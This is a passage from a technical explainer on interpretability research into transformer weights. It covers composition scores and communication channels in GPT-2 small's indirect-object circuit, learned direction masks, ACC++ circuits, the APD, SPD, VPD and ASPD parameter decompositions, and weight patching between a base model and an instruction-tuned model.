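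score(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖).

Here W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. W₂ is the later head's OV matrix if we are studying its value input, its QK matrix for the key input, and the transpose of its QK matrix for the query input.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tried this score on GPT-2 small, where the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) already shows which heads interact. Pairs of heads that were known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. The researchers then replaced W₁ with a single term of its SVD, σ_k u_k v_kᵀ. The singular value cancels, which leaves

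score_k = ‖W₂u_k‖ / ‖W₂‖.

The score for a single term depends only on how strongly the later head reads the direction u_k. Splitting the matrix into these terms also helps explain why the original score is noisy. The whole matrix's squared score is an average of the terms' squared scores, weighted by σ_k², so one strong connection can be hard to detect among 63 weak ones.

For example, a random direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream typically scores about 0.036. If one term of a head scores 0.3, the other 63 score 0.036, and all the singular values are equal, the whole matrix scores only 0.052. A term that scores eight times the chance level therefore raises the head's overall score by less than 50%, and by even less if its singular value is small.

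Scoring the terms separately made the known connections stand out. Term 2 of S-inhibition head 8.6 (written 8.6.2, counting from zero) connected strongly to the query of name mover head 9.9, scoring five standard deviations above the average of head 8.6's terms. The other S-inhibition heads also had dominant terms. Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two terms that connected strongly to the S-inhibition heads' values. On sequences of random tokens, these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones fairly well. Merullo and colleagues call such directions communication channels.

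They found no such channel between previous-token head 4.11 and the keys of induction head 5.5, although the IOI study had traced a connection there by path patching. Two heads can therefore interact even when no single term stands out.

### Removing and controlling a channel

To test whether GPT-2 small uses the S-inhibition channels, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value to zero, rebuilt the head's value and output matrices, and ran the edited model on IOI prompts. They measured the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention weight on the correct name minus its weight on the first occurrence of the repeated name. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and the unedited model averaged about 0.7.

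Removing the term with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, but the score changed little for head 7.3. These effects are modest, but each edit removed only one direction from one head and left the other S-inhibition heads intact.

The researchers also did the opposite and kept only one term in each S-inhibition head. The inhibition score was still about 0.3 when they kept the terms with the highest composition scores, but 0.04 when they kept those with the largest singular values. A term's composition with the later head was thus a much better guide to its importance than its singular value.

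Another experiment replaced the whole output of an S-inhibition head with a chosen multiple of one singular direction. It used 200 prompts, half with the right name first and half with the repeated name first. Pushing the output one way along direction 8.10.1 made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and pushing it the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. The S-inhibition head's output no longer depended on the prompt, so the direction must represent a position ("avoid the first name") and not a particular name. Other singular terms and randomly chosen heads didn't have this effect.

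To test the model's answer as well as its attention, Merullo and colleagues patched the inhibition channel between minimally different IOI prompts. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average, and the model switched to the other name on 35% of prompts. A direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for this task removed 111.5% of the logit difference and switched the answer on 45.1% of prompts. A patch can give a misleading result by working through a normally inactive pathway. That risk is lower here because Merullo and colleagues selected the channel from the weights instead of searching for a direction that changed the answer. Some risk remains because the known IOI circuit guided their choice of heads.

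The paper reports a similar structure in Pythia-160M. One S-inhibition head, 6.6, communicates with a name mover head mostly through a single term. Adding that term from the fully trained model to earlier checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

### What happens with longer lists

The S-inhibition heads are also active on ordinary text, especially in comma-separated lists. Merullo and colleagues therefore built a task in which the first sentence lists several objects to buy and the second repeats all but one in a different order. The model has to supply the missing object. GPT-2 small becomes less accurate as the list grows and tends to name the last object whether or not it is correct.

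When the list had more than two objects, changing one inhibition direction moved head 9.9's attention only between the first and last objects. Merullo and colleagues then varied three directions together, testing every combination of 21 values for each. Different regions of this three-dimensional space made head 9.9 attend to different positions in the list. Each added object took up a new wedge of the space, and at around nine or ten objects the wedges became small and fragmented.

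When the researchers set the three directions to a region that matched the position of the correct answer, accuracy on three objects rose from 64% to 86%. On eight objects it rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four. They had to know the answer's position to choose the region, so the intervention can't be used to improve the model at the task. But the gains show that the name mover could often have selected the right object if the inhibition heads had sent it a better signal, which supports their explanation that the channel runs out of capacity. They tested the mechanism only in GPT-2 small. Models of up to 6.9 billion weights also do worse on long lists, but possibly for other reasons.

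### A strong connection with a weak effect

Composition scores can also suggest connections that nobody has studied. Merullo and colleagues searched all the earlier heads for terms that connect to the query of name mover 9.9. The highest-scoring term was 8.3.0, which comes from a head outside the IOI circuit.

Removing this term lowered the inhibition score on IOI by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 doesn't copy names either. When the researchers converted each head's output to vocabulary scores, the top token always matched the attended token for head 9.9 but never for head 8.3.

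On ordinary text, head 8.3 often seemed to attend to plausible next words. The researchers tested this with sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the". The head gave the noun about 35% of its attention when the noun suited the verb and about 5% when it didn't. Adding a large multiple of direction 8.3.0 to the residual stream raised head 9.9's attention to the word that head 8.3 had selected only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect varied between examples.

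The strongest connection in the weights had almost no effect on IOI and a small, unreliable one elsewhere. This may be partly because the two heads attend to different tokens of a phrase such as "the corridor". Merullo and colleagues do not determine the head's exact function.

### Learning which directions a task needs

Instead of testing a few directions chosen in advance, Ahmad and colleagues learn a mask over all the singular directions of GPT-2 small at once. Each direction gets a number m_k between 0 and 1. For OV and MLP matrices, the output becomes

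sum over k of σ_k [m_k (v_k · x) + (1 − m_k)(v_k · x̃)] u_k,

where x is the current input and x̃ is the stored input from a corrupted run. As in edge pruning, a mask of 1 keeps the current value and a mask of 0 replaces it with the corrupted one. This is noising at a finer resolution, with one direction changed instead of a whole head.

In QK matrices, a direction with a mask of 0 adds nothing to the attention score. Ahmad and colleagues chose this because they found that mixing clean and corrupted scores in a single softmax could make useful directions look unnecessary. Masking therefore zero-ablates a QK direction but replaces the value of an OV or MLP direction with a corrupted one.

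Gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise the KL divergence from the full model plus a sparsity penalty:

KL(full model, masked model) + λ · (sum of all m_k).

The researchers count a direction as kept if its final mask is above 0.01.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not reported | 0.33 |
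| Gendered pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Exact match is the proportion of prompts on which the masked model and the full model make the same prediction. On IOI, their predictions differ on almost a quarter of prompts. The exact match of 0.33 on Greater-Than is hard to judge, because many years are correct and a small change in probabilities can change which one is ranked first. Still, it doesn't support the researchers' statement that pruning over 95% of directions has minimal impact on performance.

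The percentages also make the result look simpler than it is. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 singular directions across these matrices. The IOI mask removes most of them but still keeps roughly 3,200, far more than a person can interpret one by one.

The learned selection contains information about the task. It gave a much lower KL divergence than keeping random directions or those with the largest singular values. Mask values also tended to be higher in the name movers and their backups than in heads outside the IOI circuit.

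### Several functions in one head

Ahmad and colleagues looked most closely at the QK matrix of name mover 9.6. They computed how much each singular term added to the attention score of each word. Three of the terms that the mask kept had recognisable patterns (the numbering here starts at 1):

| Term | Mask | Pattern in the attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | very high for the first token of the prompt, low elsewhere |
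| 7 | 0.64 | +3.52 on average for names and other entities, −4.44 for action words such as "went" and "gave" |
| 28 | 0.97 | high for names, often higher at the first mention |

This suggests that "name mover" is too simple a description, because the head's attention combines several criteria. But the labels come from patterns on IOI prompts, not from removing each term separately, and they don't fit perfectly. Term 28 supposedly detects important names, but its score was 2.9 to 3.9 for "and" and only 2.07 for the second mention of "Kevin".

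Other heads have terms with similar or more specialised patterns. In head 9.9, term 16 scores the second mention of a name 2.31 lower than the first on average, which would help the head avoid the repeated name. In head 10.0, term 20 favours the right name on 54% to 59% of prompts. This is only slightly above the 50% expected by chance, though Ahmad and colleagues interpret it as a partial bias toward the right answer.

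The Greater-Than task shows that a term can look relevant even when other terms make it unnecessary. In head 9.1, six terms often gave their highest score to the two digits that the answer must exceed. Term 26 did so on 90.9% of prompts, yet its mask was almost zero, while terms 59 and 37 did so on about 82% and had masks of 1. However, a mask near zero doesn't prove that the term is unused in the unmodified model, because gradient descent may keep one of several interchangeable terms and discard the rest.

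### Swapping the pronoun directions

The pronoun task gives a more direct test of what a direction does. Some OV directions point toward "he" or "she" when converted to vocabulary scores, and their activations differ between prompts about men and prompts about women. For each selected direction, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activation a_k on a given prompt with a′_k, the average for the opposite gender. They did this by adding

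(a′_k − a_k) σ_k u_k

to the final residual stream. For example, one direction in head 9.7 that points toward "he" has an average activation of 0.115 on "he" prompts and −0.453 on "she" prompts, and the swap exchanges these values. The researchers also multiplied the change by factors of up to 20.

| Prompts | Factor | Logit difference before | After | Correct predictions that switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
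| "he" | 1 | 2.53 | −1.10 | 83.5% |
| "he" | 2 | 2.53 | −3.82 | 100% |
| "she" | 1 | 2.84 | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| "she" | 2 | 2.84 | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| "she" | 5 | 2.84 | −9.87 | 100% |

With activations of natural size, these swaps changed most "he" predictions but very few "she" predictions. The "perfect accuracy" that Ahmad and colleagues report for flipping pronoun predictions holds only when the activations are amplified.

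Amplified swaps are also weak evidence. Only normalisation and the unembedding follow the final residual stream, so a large enough push along almost any direction that favours "she" over "he" will change the answer. The vocabulary scores had already shown which way these directions point. The unamplified swap is more informative because it tests whether the actual differences between prompts are large enough to affect the prediction.

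The size of the effect is clearer than the difference between "he" and "she" prompts, which may be partly an artefact. Doubling the swap lowered the logit difference by a further 2.7 in both groups, which suggests that the effect is close to linear. If so, the starting values should have been about 1.6 and 3.8, not the reported 2.5 and 2.8.

Because the change enters at the end of the network, it measures only the direct effect of these directions. It can't show whether later heads or MLPs also use them, or how the model recognised the name's gender. In their discussion of limitations, Ahmad and colleagues say that the method does not yet fully explain the causal role of each direction, and that telling causal mediation apart from correlation "remains an open challenge". They suggest combining the masks with activation patching.

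### Tracing why a head attends

Attention-causal communication (ACC), which Franco and Crovella introduced in 2025, is designed to explain why a head attended to one token and not another, which attribution graphs can't do. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents an improved version called ACC++. It works on one prompt at a time and needs a single forward pass, with no corrupted prompt or replacement model.

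Suppose a head at position i attends strongly to a token at position s. ACC++ looks for the earlier components that caused this, and for the directions they used:

1. Write the residual stream at position i as the sum of the vectors o_c that the earlier components added.
2. Split each of these vectors along the singular directions u_k of the head's QK matrix. Every pair of a component c and a direction k is a candidate signal.
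3. Calculate what each candidate adds to the attention score of every source token j. In GPT-2 small this is σ_k (u_k · o_c)(v_k · x_j)/√64, and the candidates together add up to the full score.
4. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight on s, starting from equal attention to all tokens.
5. Remove the candidates one by one, beginning with the highest contribution, and recompute the attention each time. Stop when the weight on s falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.
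6. Do the same on the source side, using the directions v_k and removing each candidate from all source tokens.

ACC++ starts its search at components that directly affect the answer's logit. Whenever a signal comes from another head, it traces that head's attention in the same way, continuing until no heads remain. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the embedding, 108 earlier heads and 9 earlier MLPs give about 7,500 candidates. Testing them is fast because each removal requires only a new softmax, not another run of the model.

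#### A small example

Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, and three candidates add the following amounts to their scores.

| Candidate | Score for token 1 | Score for token 2 | Contribution to attention on token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 0.45 |

The softmax gives token 1 a weight of 0.95, which is 0.45 above an equal split. Candidate Q contributes nothing because it raises both scores equally. With a threshold of 0.6, ACC++ selects P and R as the signals. It first removes P, which lowers the weight to 0.73, and then R, which lowers it to 0.5.

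The original ACC method used a linear approximation to the softmax and chose components and directions separately, so it included many that weren't needed. In ACC++, the threshold is a multiple of the weight each token would get under equal attention. For IOI the multiple was 2.5, so the threshold is 0.125 when a head can attend to 20 tokens. The researchers chose the multiple from the distribution of attention weights and describe it as a heuristic. A lower multiple gives larger graphs.

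For models with rotary position encoding, ACC++ applies the rotations and any biases to the token vectors, so each head has a single QK matrix and a single SVD. Merullo and colleagues had named rotary models as a limitation of their approach to queries and keys.

### What ACC++ circuits explain

The new method makes the graphs much smaller, especially in Gemma-2-2B. These are averages per prompt:

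| Task and model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Pronouns, Gemma-2-2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |

Most signals use only one singular direction. The circuits ACC++ finds reportedly overlap heavily with those found by path patching, ACDC, edge pruning and edge attribution patching. This agreement about which parts a circuit contains is encouraging because ACC++ uses no corrupted prompts, but it doesn't show whether the circuit can produce the answer.

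ACC++ selects signals whose removal would stop a head from attending strongly to a token, but that head's output may matter little for the answer. ACC++ also has no edges for signals that change what a head copies without changing where it attends. In IOI, for example, the duplicate-token heads act on the S-inhibition heads through their values. The method doesn't trace back through MLPs either, so if an MLP writes an important signal, the trace doesn't show what caused the MLP to write it.

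The researchers tested the output on IOI by removing or strengthening some of the selected signals in the running model. This often changed the model's performance measurably, while doing the same to random signals had much weaker effects. The residual stream before and after the intervention had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so large disruptions to the stream probably don't explain the result. These tests show that some signals affect the answer, but not that the traced circuit could produce it if everything else were ablated.

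#### Labels for the signals

The researchers labelled signals much as others label sparse autoencoder features. One language model wrote a description of 40 passages in which a pair of tokens matched the signal strongly, and a second used the description to try to tell 20 of those passages from 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the second model judged the matching passages to fit the description significantly more often than the random ones.

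By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The test covered tens of thousands of signals from 100 IOI prompts. Passing it shows that a description is better than chance but, as the researchers say, not how good the description is. The second model's median accuracy was 0.70 for signals from GPT-2 small, 0.65 for Pythia-160M and 0.60 for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.76 in earlier work on sparse autoencoder features.

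A label may also fit the prompt under study only loosely. One signal in an IOI circuit was labeled "the second element in a parallel pair or sequence". Many of the passages behind this label were computer code, with pairs such as "x" and "y" or "col1" and "col2". On the IOI prompt, the signal concerned "Kelly" in "Jack and Kelly". The label makes sense there, but extending it from variable names to people takes some interpretation.

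### Different prompts, different circuits

ACC++ produces a circuit for every prompt, so circuits can be compared before they are averaged. The researchers used IOI prompts with 15 different wordings, each with both orders of the names. They measured how many pairs of edges and singular directions two circuits shared, and grouped similar circuits.

GPT-2 small's circuits formed two groups, one for each order of the names, and wording hardly mattered. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller groups based on wording.

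Many of GPT-2's signals were the same for both name orders, but the signals that name mover head 9.9 received at the final token pointed in partly opposite directions between the two orders. This agrees with Merullo and colleagues' intervention results. If one end of a direction means "avoid the first name" and the other end means "avoid the second", a signal along it should change sign when the names are swapped.

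The source tokens also received different signals depending on the prompt. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 used this signal to find the answer. The same signal can't identify the answer in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", where the answer comes first, so head 9.9 relied on signals with vaguer labels, such as one for tokens in parallel structures that repeat or mirror an earlier element. Language models wrote these labels and helped select the paths for the summary, so the interpretation of the signals is less certain than the finding that they differ.

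The same approach works across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, IOI circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by the prompt's language (English, Spanish, French or Portuguese). The model reused many of the same heads in all four languages but often sent them different signals. Comparing only the heads would have missed this difference. Circuits were also more alike in more closely related languages, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genetic distance, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

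## Learned weight decompositions and weight patching

SVD mixed the two rules in the earlier example matrix, but the inputs can separate them. Rule 1 reads and writes along (1, 0), and rule 2 reads along (0.6, 0.8) and writes along (0, 1). On the input (0.8, −0.6), rule 2 reads 0, so deleting it doesn't change the output. On the input (0, 1), the same is true of rule 1. But each of the two SVD terms writes a vector of length 0.57 on both inputs, so deleting either term changes the output.

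If a model's inputs are mostly of these two kinds, we can find the rules by checking which pieces of the matrix can be removed on each input. Parameter decomposition methods make this a training objective by searching for pieces that add up to the model's weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

### From APD to SPD

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and write it as a sum of vectors of the same length, so a single piece can span several layers. For each batch of inputs, training repeats three steps:

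1. Use gradients to estimate how much each piece matters to the output.
2. Run the network with only the highest-scoring pieces, whose number the researcher fixes in advance.
3. Adjust those pieces so that the output moves closer to the original network's.

One further loss term pushes the sum of the pieces toward the original weights, and another penalises pieces that have high rank or span many layers. Braun and colleagues tested APD only on small artificial networks. In a network that stores five features in two dimensions, APD found one piece per feature.

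APD doesn't scale well, because every piece takes as much memory as the whole network. It also relies on gradient estimates, which can be badly wrong, and on a good guess at the number of active pieces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses all three problems with a method called SPD. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory. A small trained network predicts how necessary each subcomponent is on each input, so the number of active ones doesn't have to be chosen in advance. SPD then multiplies the unnecessary subcomponents by random factors and checks whether the output stays the same, instead of relying on gradient estimates.

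On the five-feature network, APD's pieces pointed in the right directions but were about 10% too short, while SPD's were within 1% of the right length. SPD also succeeded on a version of the network with an identity matrix inserted in the middle, where APD failed. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix but used only the correct number, five for the features and two for the identity matrix.

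SPD's results still depend on how strongly training penalises active subcomponents. In a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, SPD split the MLP's output matrix into 50 subcomponents that were active together, which the researchers interpret as a single mechanism. With a stronger penalty, it split the matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function, much as APD had. The researchers consider that split wrong, partly because it reproduced the network's output less accurately.

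### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from Bushnaq and colleagues, builds on SPD and was the first of these methods to decompose a full language model. It works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as W = (sum over c of u_c v_cᵀ) + Δ. Each subcomponent reads along v_c and writes along u_c, and there can be more of them than the rank of W. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and a loss term keeps it small.
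2. Train a separate network to predict the causal importance g of every subcomponent at every token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed in full).
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask m between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore stays intact, while one with g = 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. The remainder always has g = 0.
4. Run the model with the masked weights and measure the KL divergence from its original output. Do this once with random masks, and once with masks that gradient ascent has adjusted to make the divergence as large as possible.
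5. Update the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce both divergences, while penalising high importance values.

The toy model with components A and B shows why random masks aren't enough. Suppose A and B each consist of one subcomponent, with predicted importances of 0.4 and 0. In the clean run, A writes between 0.8 and 2, and B adds up to a quarter of that. The output y drops below 1 only if both masks are low, which occurs in about 8% of random draws. The adversary sets the masks to the worst case, with A at 0.4 and B at 0, which gives y = 0.8. To pass this test, A's importance has to rise to 0.5.

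The masks also test many combinations of removals, not just removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. If one subcomponent writes 1 and another writes −1 in the same direction, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one changes the output. VPD therefore has to count both as important.

VPD's other main addition to SPD is a penalty on how often a subcomponent is needed. Two unrelated rules can sometimes fit into a single rank-one matrix, and the ordinary importance penalty gives no reason to separate them. If n is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch of N tokens (with each value raised to a power p), the extra penalty is

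(n/N) · log₂(1 + n).

Ignoring the division by N, the penalty is 200 × 7.65 = 1,530 for one subcomponent needed on 200 tokens, and 2 × 100 × 6.66 = 1,332 for two subcomponents needed on 100 tokens each, so training favours the split.

Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD to an SVD that can return more components than the matrix's rank and chooses them by their downstream effects. A change of basis inside an attention head doesn't alter the effect of removing a subcomponent, so VPD can also decompose the query and key matrices separately. Unlike SVD, it needs text, a second network and a choice of weights for five loss terms.

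### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million weights, and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 were ever important, and each token needed 205 on average. SVD would return at most 18,432 terms for the same matrices. The decomposition as a whole therefore didn't need more subcomponents than the matrices' combined rank, although some individual matrices may have used more than their own rank.

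They then measured the model's loss on new text under different masks. For scale, they also reported how much of its training compute the original model had used when it reached each loss.

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

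The important subcomponents alone preserve much of the model's behaviour, but lose an improvement that took most of the training compute to achieve.

The decomposition is much less reliable against a stronger adversary. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly removable subcomponents are essential. Bushnaq and colleagues think VPD should do better, but they don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can combine small amounts of interference from many inactive subcomponents into a large effect that would almost never arise otherwise. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

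### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD mainly with transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate MLP layers. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active pieces. The loss rose less with VPD than with either per-layer or cross-layer transcoders, whether they counted pieces per matrix, pieces per MLP output, or active weights.

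However, the test measured the model's final output. They had trained VPD to preserve that output, but had trained the transcoders to reconstruct each layer. When they matched the training objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead. It was still more robust than the transcoders when the test objective differed from the training objective.

VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders on an intruder test of interpretability, in which a language model has to pick out the one text that doesn't activate a given piece. This held only when importances below 0.1 counted as inactive.

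VPD has a clearer advantage on feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, and it used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them each time. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. VPD avoids this because an adversary can turn unimportant subcomponents back on during training. If VPD replaced one subcomponent with ten copies, each marked as important in a different context, the adversary could turn on all ten together and make the output ten times too large.

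### Attention that spans several heads

The query, key, value and output matrices in this model cover all the heads in a layer, so one subcomponent can act in several heads. In any one head, the attention score between a destination token i and a source token j is, up to a constant factor,

sum over c and c′ of (v_c · x_i) (u_cᵀ R u_c′) (v_c′ · x_j),

where c runs over query subcomponents and c′ over key subcomponents. Only the parts of u_c and u_c′ that belong to that head count, and R is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. Each term therefore combines what the destination contains, what the source contains, and how well the two match at that distance.

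In layer 1, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 are important on almost every token, and their match is strongest at short distances. Removing subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, including head 1, which researchers would normally call a previous-token head because it places about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Removing other query subcomponents had no visible effect. This is good evidence that the heads share one mechanism. There is weaker evidence that they then copy different information, since their value matrices seem to read from mostly different directions.

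The same query subcomponent also pairs with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Their match is strongest at longer distances, and it helps several heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. Previous-token attention and boundary attention therefore share a query subcomponent but use different key subcomponents. Analysing the heads one at a time would tend to hide this overlap.

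### "The princess lost her crown"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. To find the subcomponents responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and learned new importance values for this one prediction. They did this once with random and adversarial masks, and once by deleting all the unimportant subcomponents.

| Training of the importance values | Subcomponents kept | "her", rest deleted | "her", random masks | "her", adversarial masks |
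|---|---|---|---|---|
| With random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| By deletion only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two routes. In the first, layer 0 detects that "princess" is a female noun, and attention in layer 3 carries this information to "lost". In the second, layer 2 detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns. Removing the last subcomponent on the first route from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his".

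These six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", and they give it a higher probability than the full model does because deleting everything else also removes the support for other words. When the adversary turns some of the deleted subcomponents back on, the prediction collapses. The larger graph is much more robust to this, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to understand all of it. It also gives "her" a higher probability than the model's 0.586, since the training rewarded a high probability for "her" instead of a match with the original output.

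For "The prince lost", the larger graph had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess graph. When run on the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the small prince graph, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts "his" by default and that evidence of a female subject overrides this default.

A second prompt shows that deletion can be misleading. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Removing the relevant attention output subcomponents in layer 1 from the full model lowers this to 0.015. But when everything outside the larger graph has already been deleted, removing the same subcomponents leaves the probability at about 1. Many circuit searches similarly delete everything outside the circuit, so Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that these searches also underestimate how much of the model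 takes part.

### Editing a subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, editing it should affect only that job. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent in layer 2 that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that raises the logit of "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text.

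They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a low-rank matrix to the existing weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit near emoticons but larger ones elsewhere. With 947 examples, its side effects were smaller in both places. The researchers had also chosen a task for which the model had dedicated subcomponents. The edit supports their account of what this subcomponent does, but when examples are available, fine-tuning is the better way to edit the model.

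VPD also leaves part of the computation unexplained. Its graphs use gradients to estimate how strongly one subcomponent affects another, so they have the usual problems with saturated attention. They also don't describe how subcomponents combine inside an MLP's activation function, so the graph alone isn't enough to calculate the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues also lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, and they note that their model is still small.

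### Tying weights to activation features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, try to reach larger models by training on the output of the matrix itself instead of the model's final output. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), approximates y = Wx as

ŷ = sum over c of g_c (v_c · x) u_c,

where g_c is either 0 or 1. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream sets these gates, so each weight piece is on exactly when its matching activation feature is. Training minimises the error in ŷ together with the autoencoder's reconstruction error. A transcoder is a special case of this setup. ASPD is more flexible because the direction that decides when a piece is active can differ from the direction that the piece reads.

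Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models into pieces, about 32 of which were active per token. The table gives accuracy on the intruder test, where chance is 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small, MLP input | Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | Qwen-3-8B, attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder version | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

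Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to a model with 8 billion weights, but decomposed only one of its matrices. The largest model they decomposed throughout was GPT-2 small, which they split into 442,368 pieces across 72 matrices. They ran the VPD baseline themselves, so its poor scores on the larger models may reflect either a real problem with scale or settings that don't suit it.

ASPD drops VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to the weights and that the model tolerate any combination of removals. Cao and colleagues found that adding these requirements had mixed or negative effects on their scores. But Bushnaq and colleagues credit tolerance to removals with preventing feature splitting, which the intruder test doesn't measure. ASPD's interpretable pieces may therefore be less tightly connected to how the model uses its weights.

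Cao and colleagues tested some pieces by subtracting them from the real matrix. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces linked to one feature had effects 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as removing random pieces did. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9. This is a fairly demanding test because subtracting a piece removes it on every token, including those where its gate was closed.

The paper also looks for pieces behind the known circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. In S-inhibition head 8.6, removing one query piece and one key piece greatly weakened the head's usual attention pattern. Pieces from the duplicate-token and induction heads fed into value pieces in head 8.6 that responded more strongly to repeated names, which fits the IOI study. Some pieces were too general to match the circuit. In induction head 5.5, for example, one key piece responded to any token after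 a name, not just the token after "John".

### Weight patching

Comparing two versions of a model is another way to connect a behaviour to the weights. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a base model and a version that further training has made better at following instructions. They copy one component's weights from the specialised model into the base model, run the patched model on the same input, and check how much of the specialised behaviour appears.

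Activation patching can't answer this question, because a component's activation also depends on everything before it. Suppose that further training changed only A in the toy model. On one prompt, A now writes 2 instead of 0, and B still writes a quarter of what A writes. The base model's output y is 0 before patching, and the table gives its value after each patch.

| Patched component | Activation from the specialised model | Weights from the specialised model |
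|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 |

If training changes component A but not the weights of a downstream component B, patching B's weights has no effect, but patching B's activation does, because that activation reflects the change in A.

Instruction following has no single right token to measure, so Sun and colleagues use an internal target. They run the specialised model with and without an instruction and average the difference between its residual streams at a chosen layer and position. This gives a direction v. If F is the similarity between a model's state at that point and v, the score for component c is

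[F(base with c's specialised weights) − F(base)] / [F(specialised) − F(base)],

averaged over many inputs. A score of 0 means that the new weights had no effect on the state's similarity to v, and 1 means that they closed the whole gap between the models.

The units are attention heads and individual MLP neurons. For a head, Sun and colleagues copy only the query and output weights, because several heads can share the same keys and values. Testing every neuron would take too long, so they first estimate the effects with gradients:

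F(patched) − F(base) ≈ sum over the copied weights of (change in the weight) × (gradient of F).

This is attribution patching applied to weights, so it is likely to have the same trouble with saturation and large changes.

Sun and colleagues report that components in early layers carry the changes that start the instruction signal, attention heads in the middle layers collect and route it, and later components turn it into a response. They also used the scores to decide how to merge several specialised models, component by component, and got the best average performance among the methods they compared. This result is useful outside evidence because it doesn't depend on the direction v, but it doesn't confirm the three stages, since the scores could help with merging for other reasons.

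Sun and colleagues measure the score F at one layer, and components after that layer can't affect it, so weight patching can find only sources before that point. They used activation patching to study the later stages. Copying one component at a time also misses changes that work only together, as when training makes one component write a new signal and another read it. And because the method depends on a difference between two models, it can't locate an ability that both have.

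### Decomposing the difference between two models

One can also subtract the base model's weights from the specialised model's and apply SVD to the difference:

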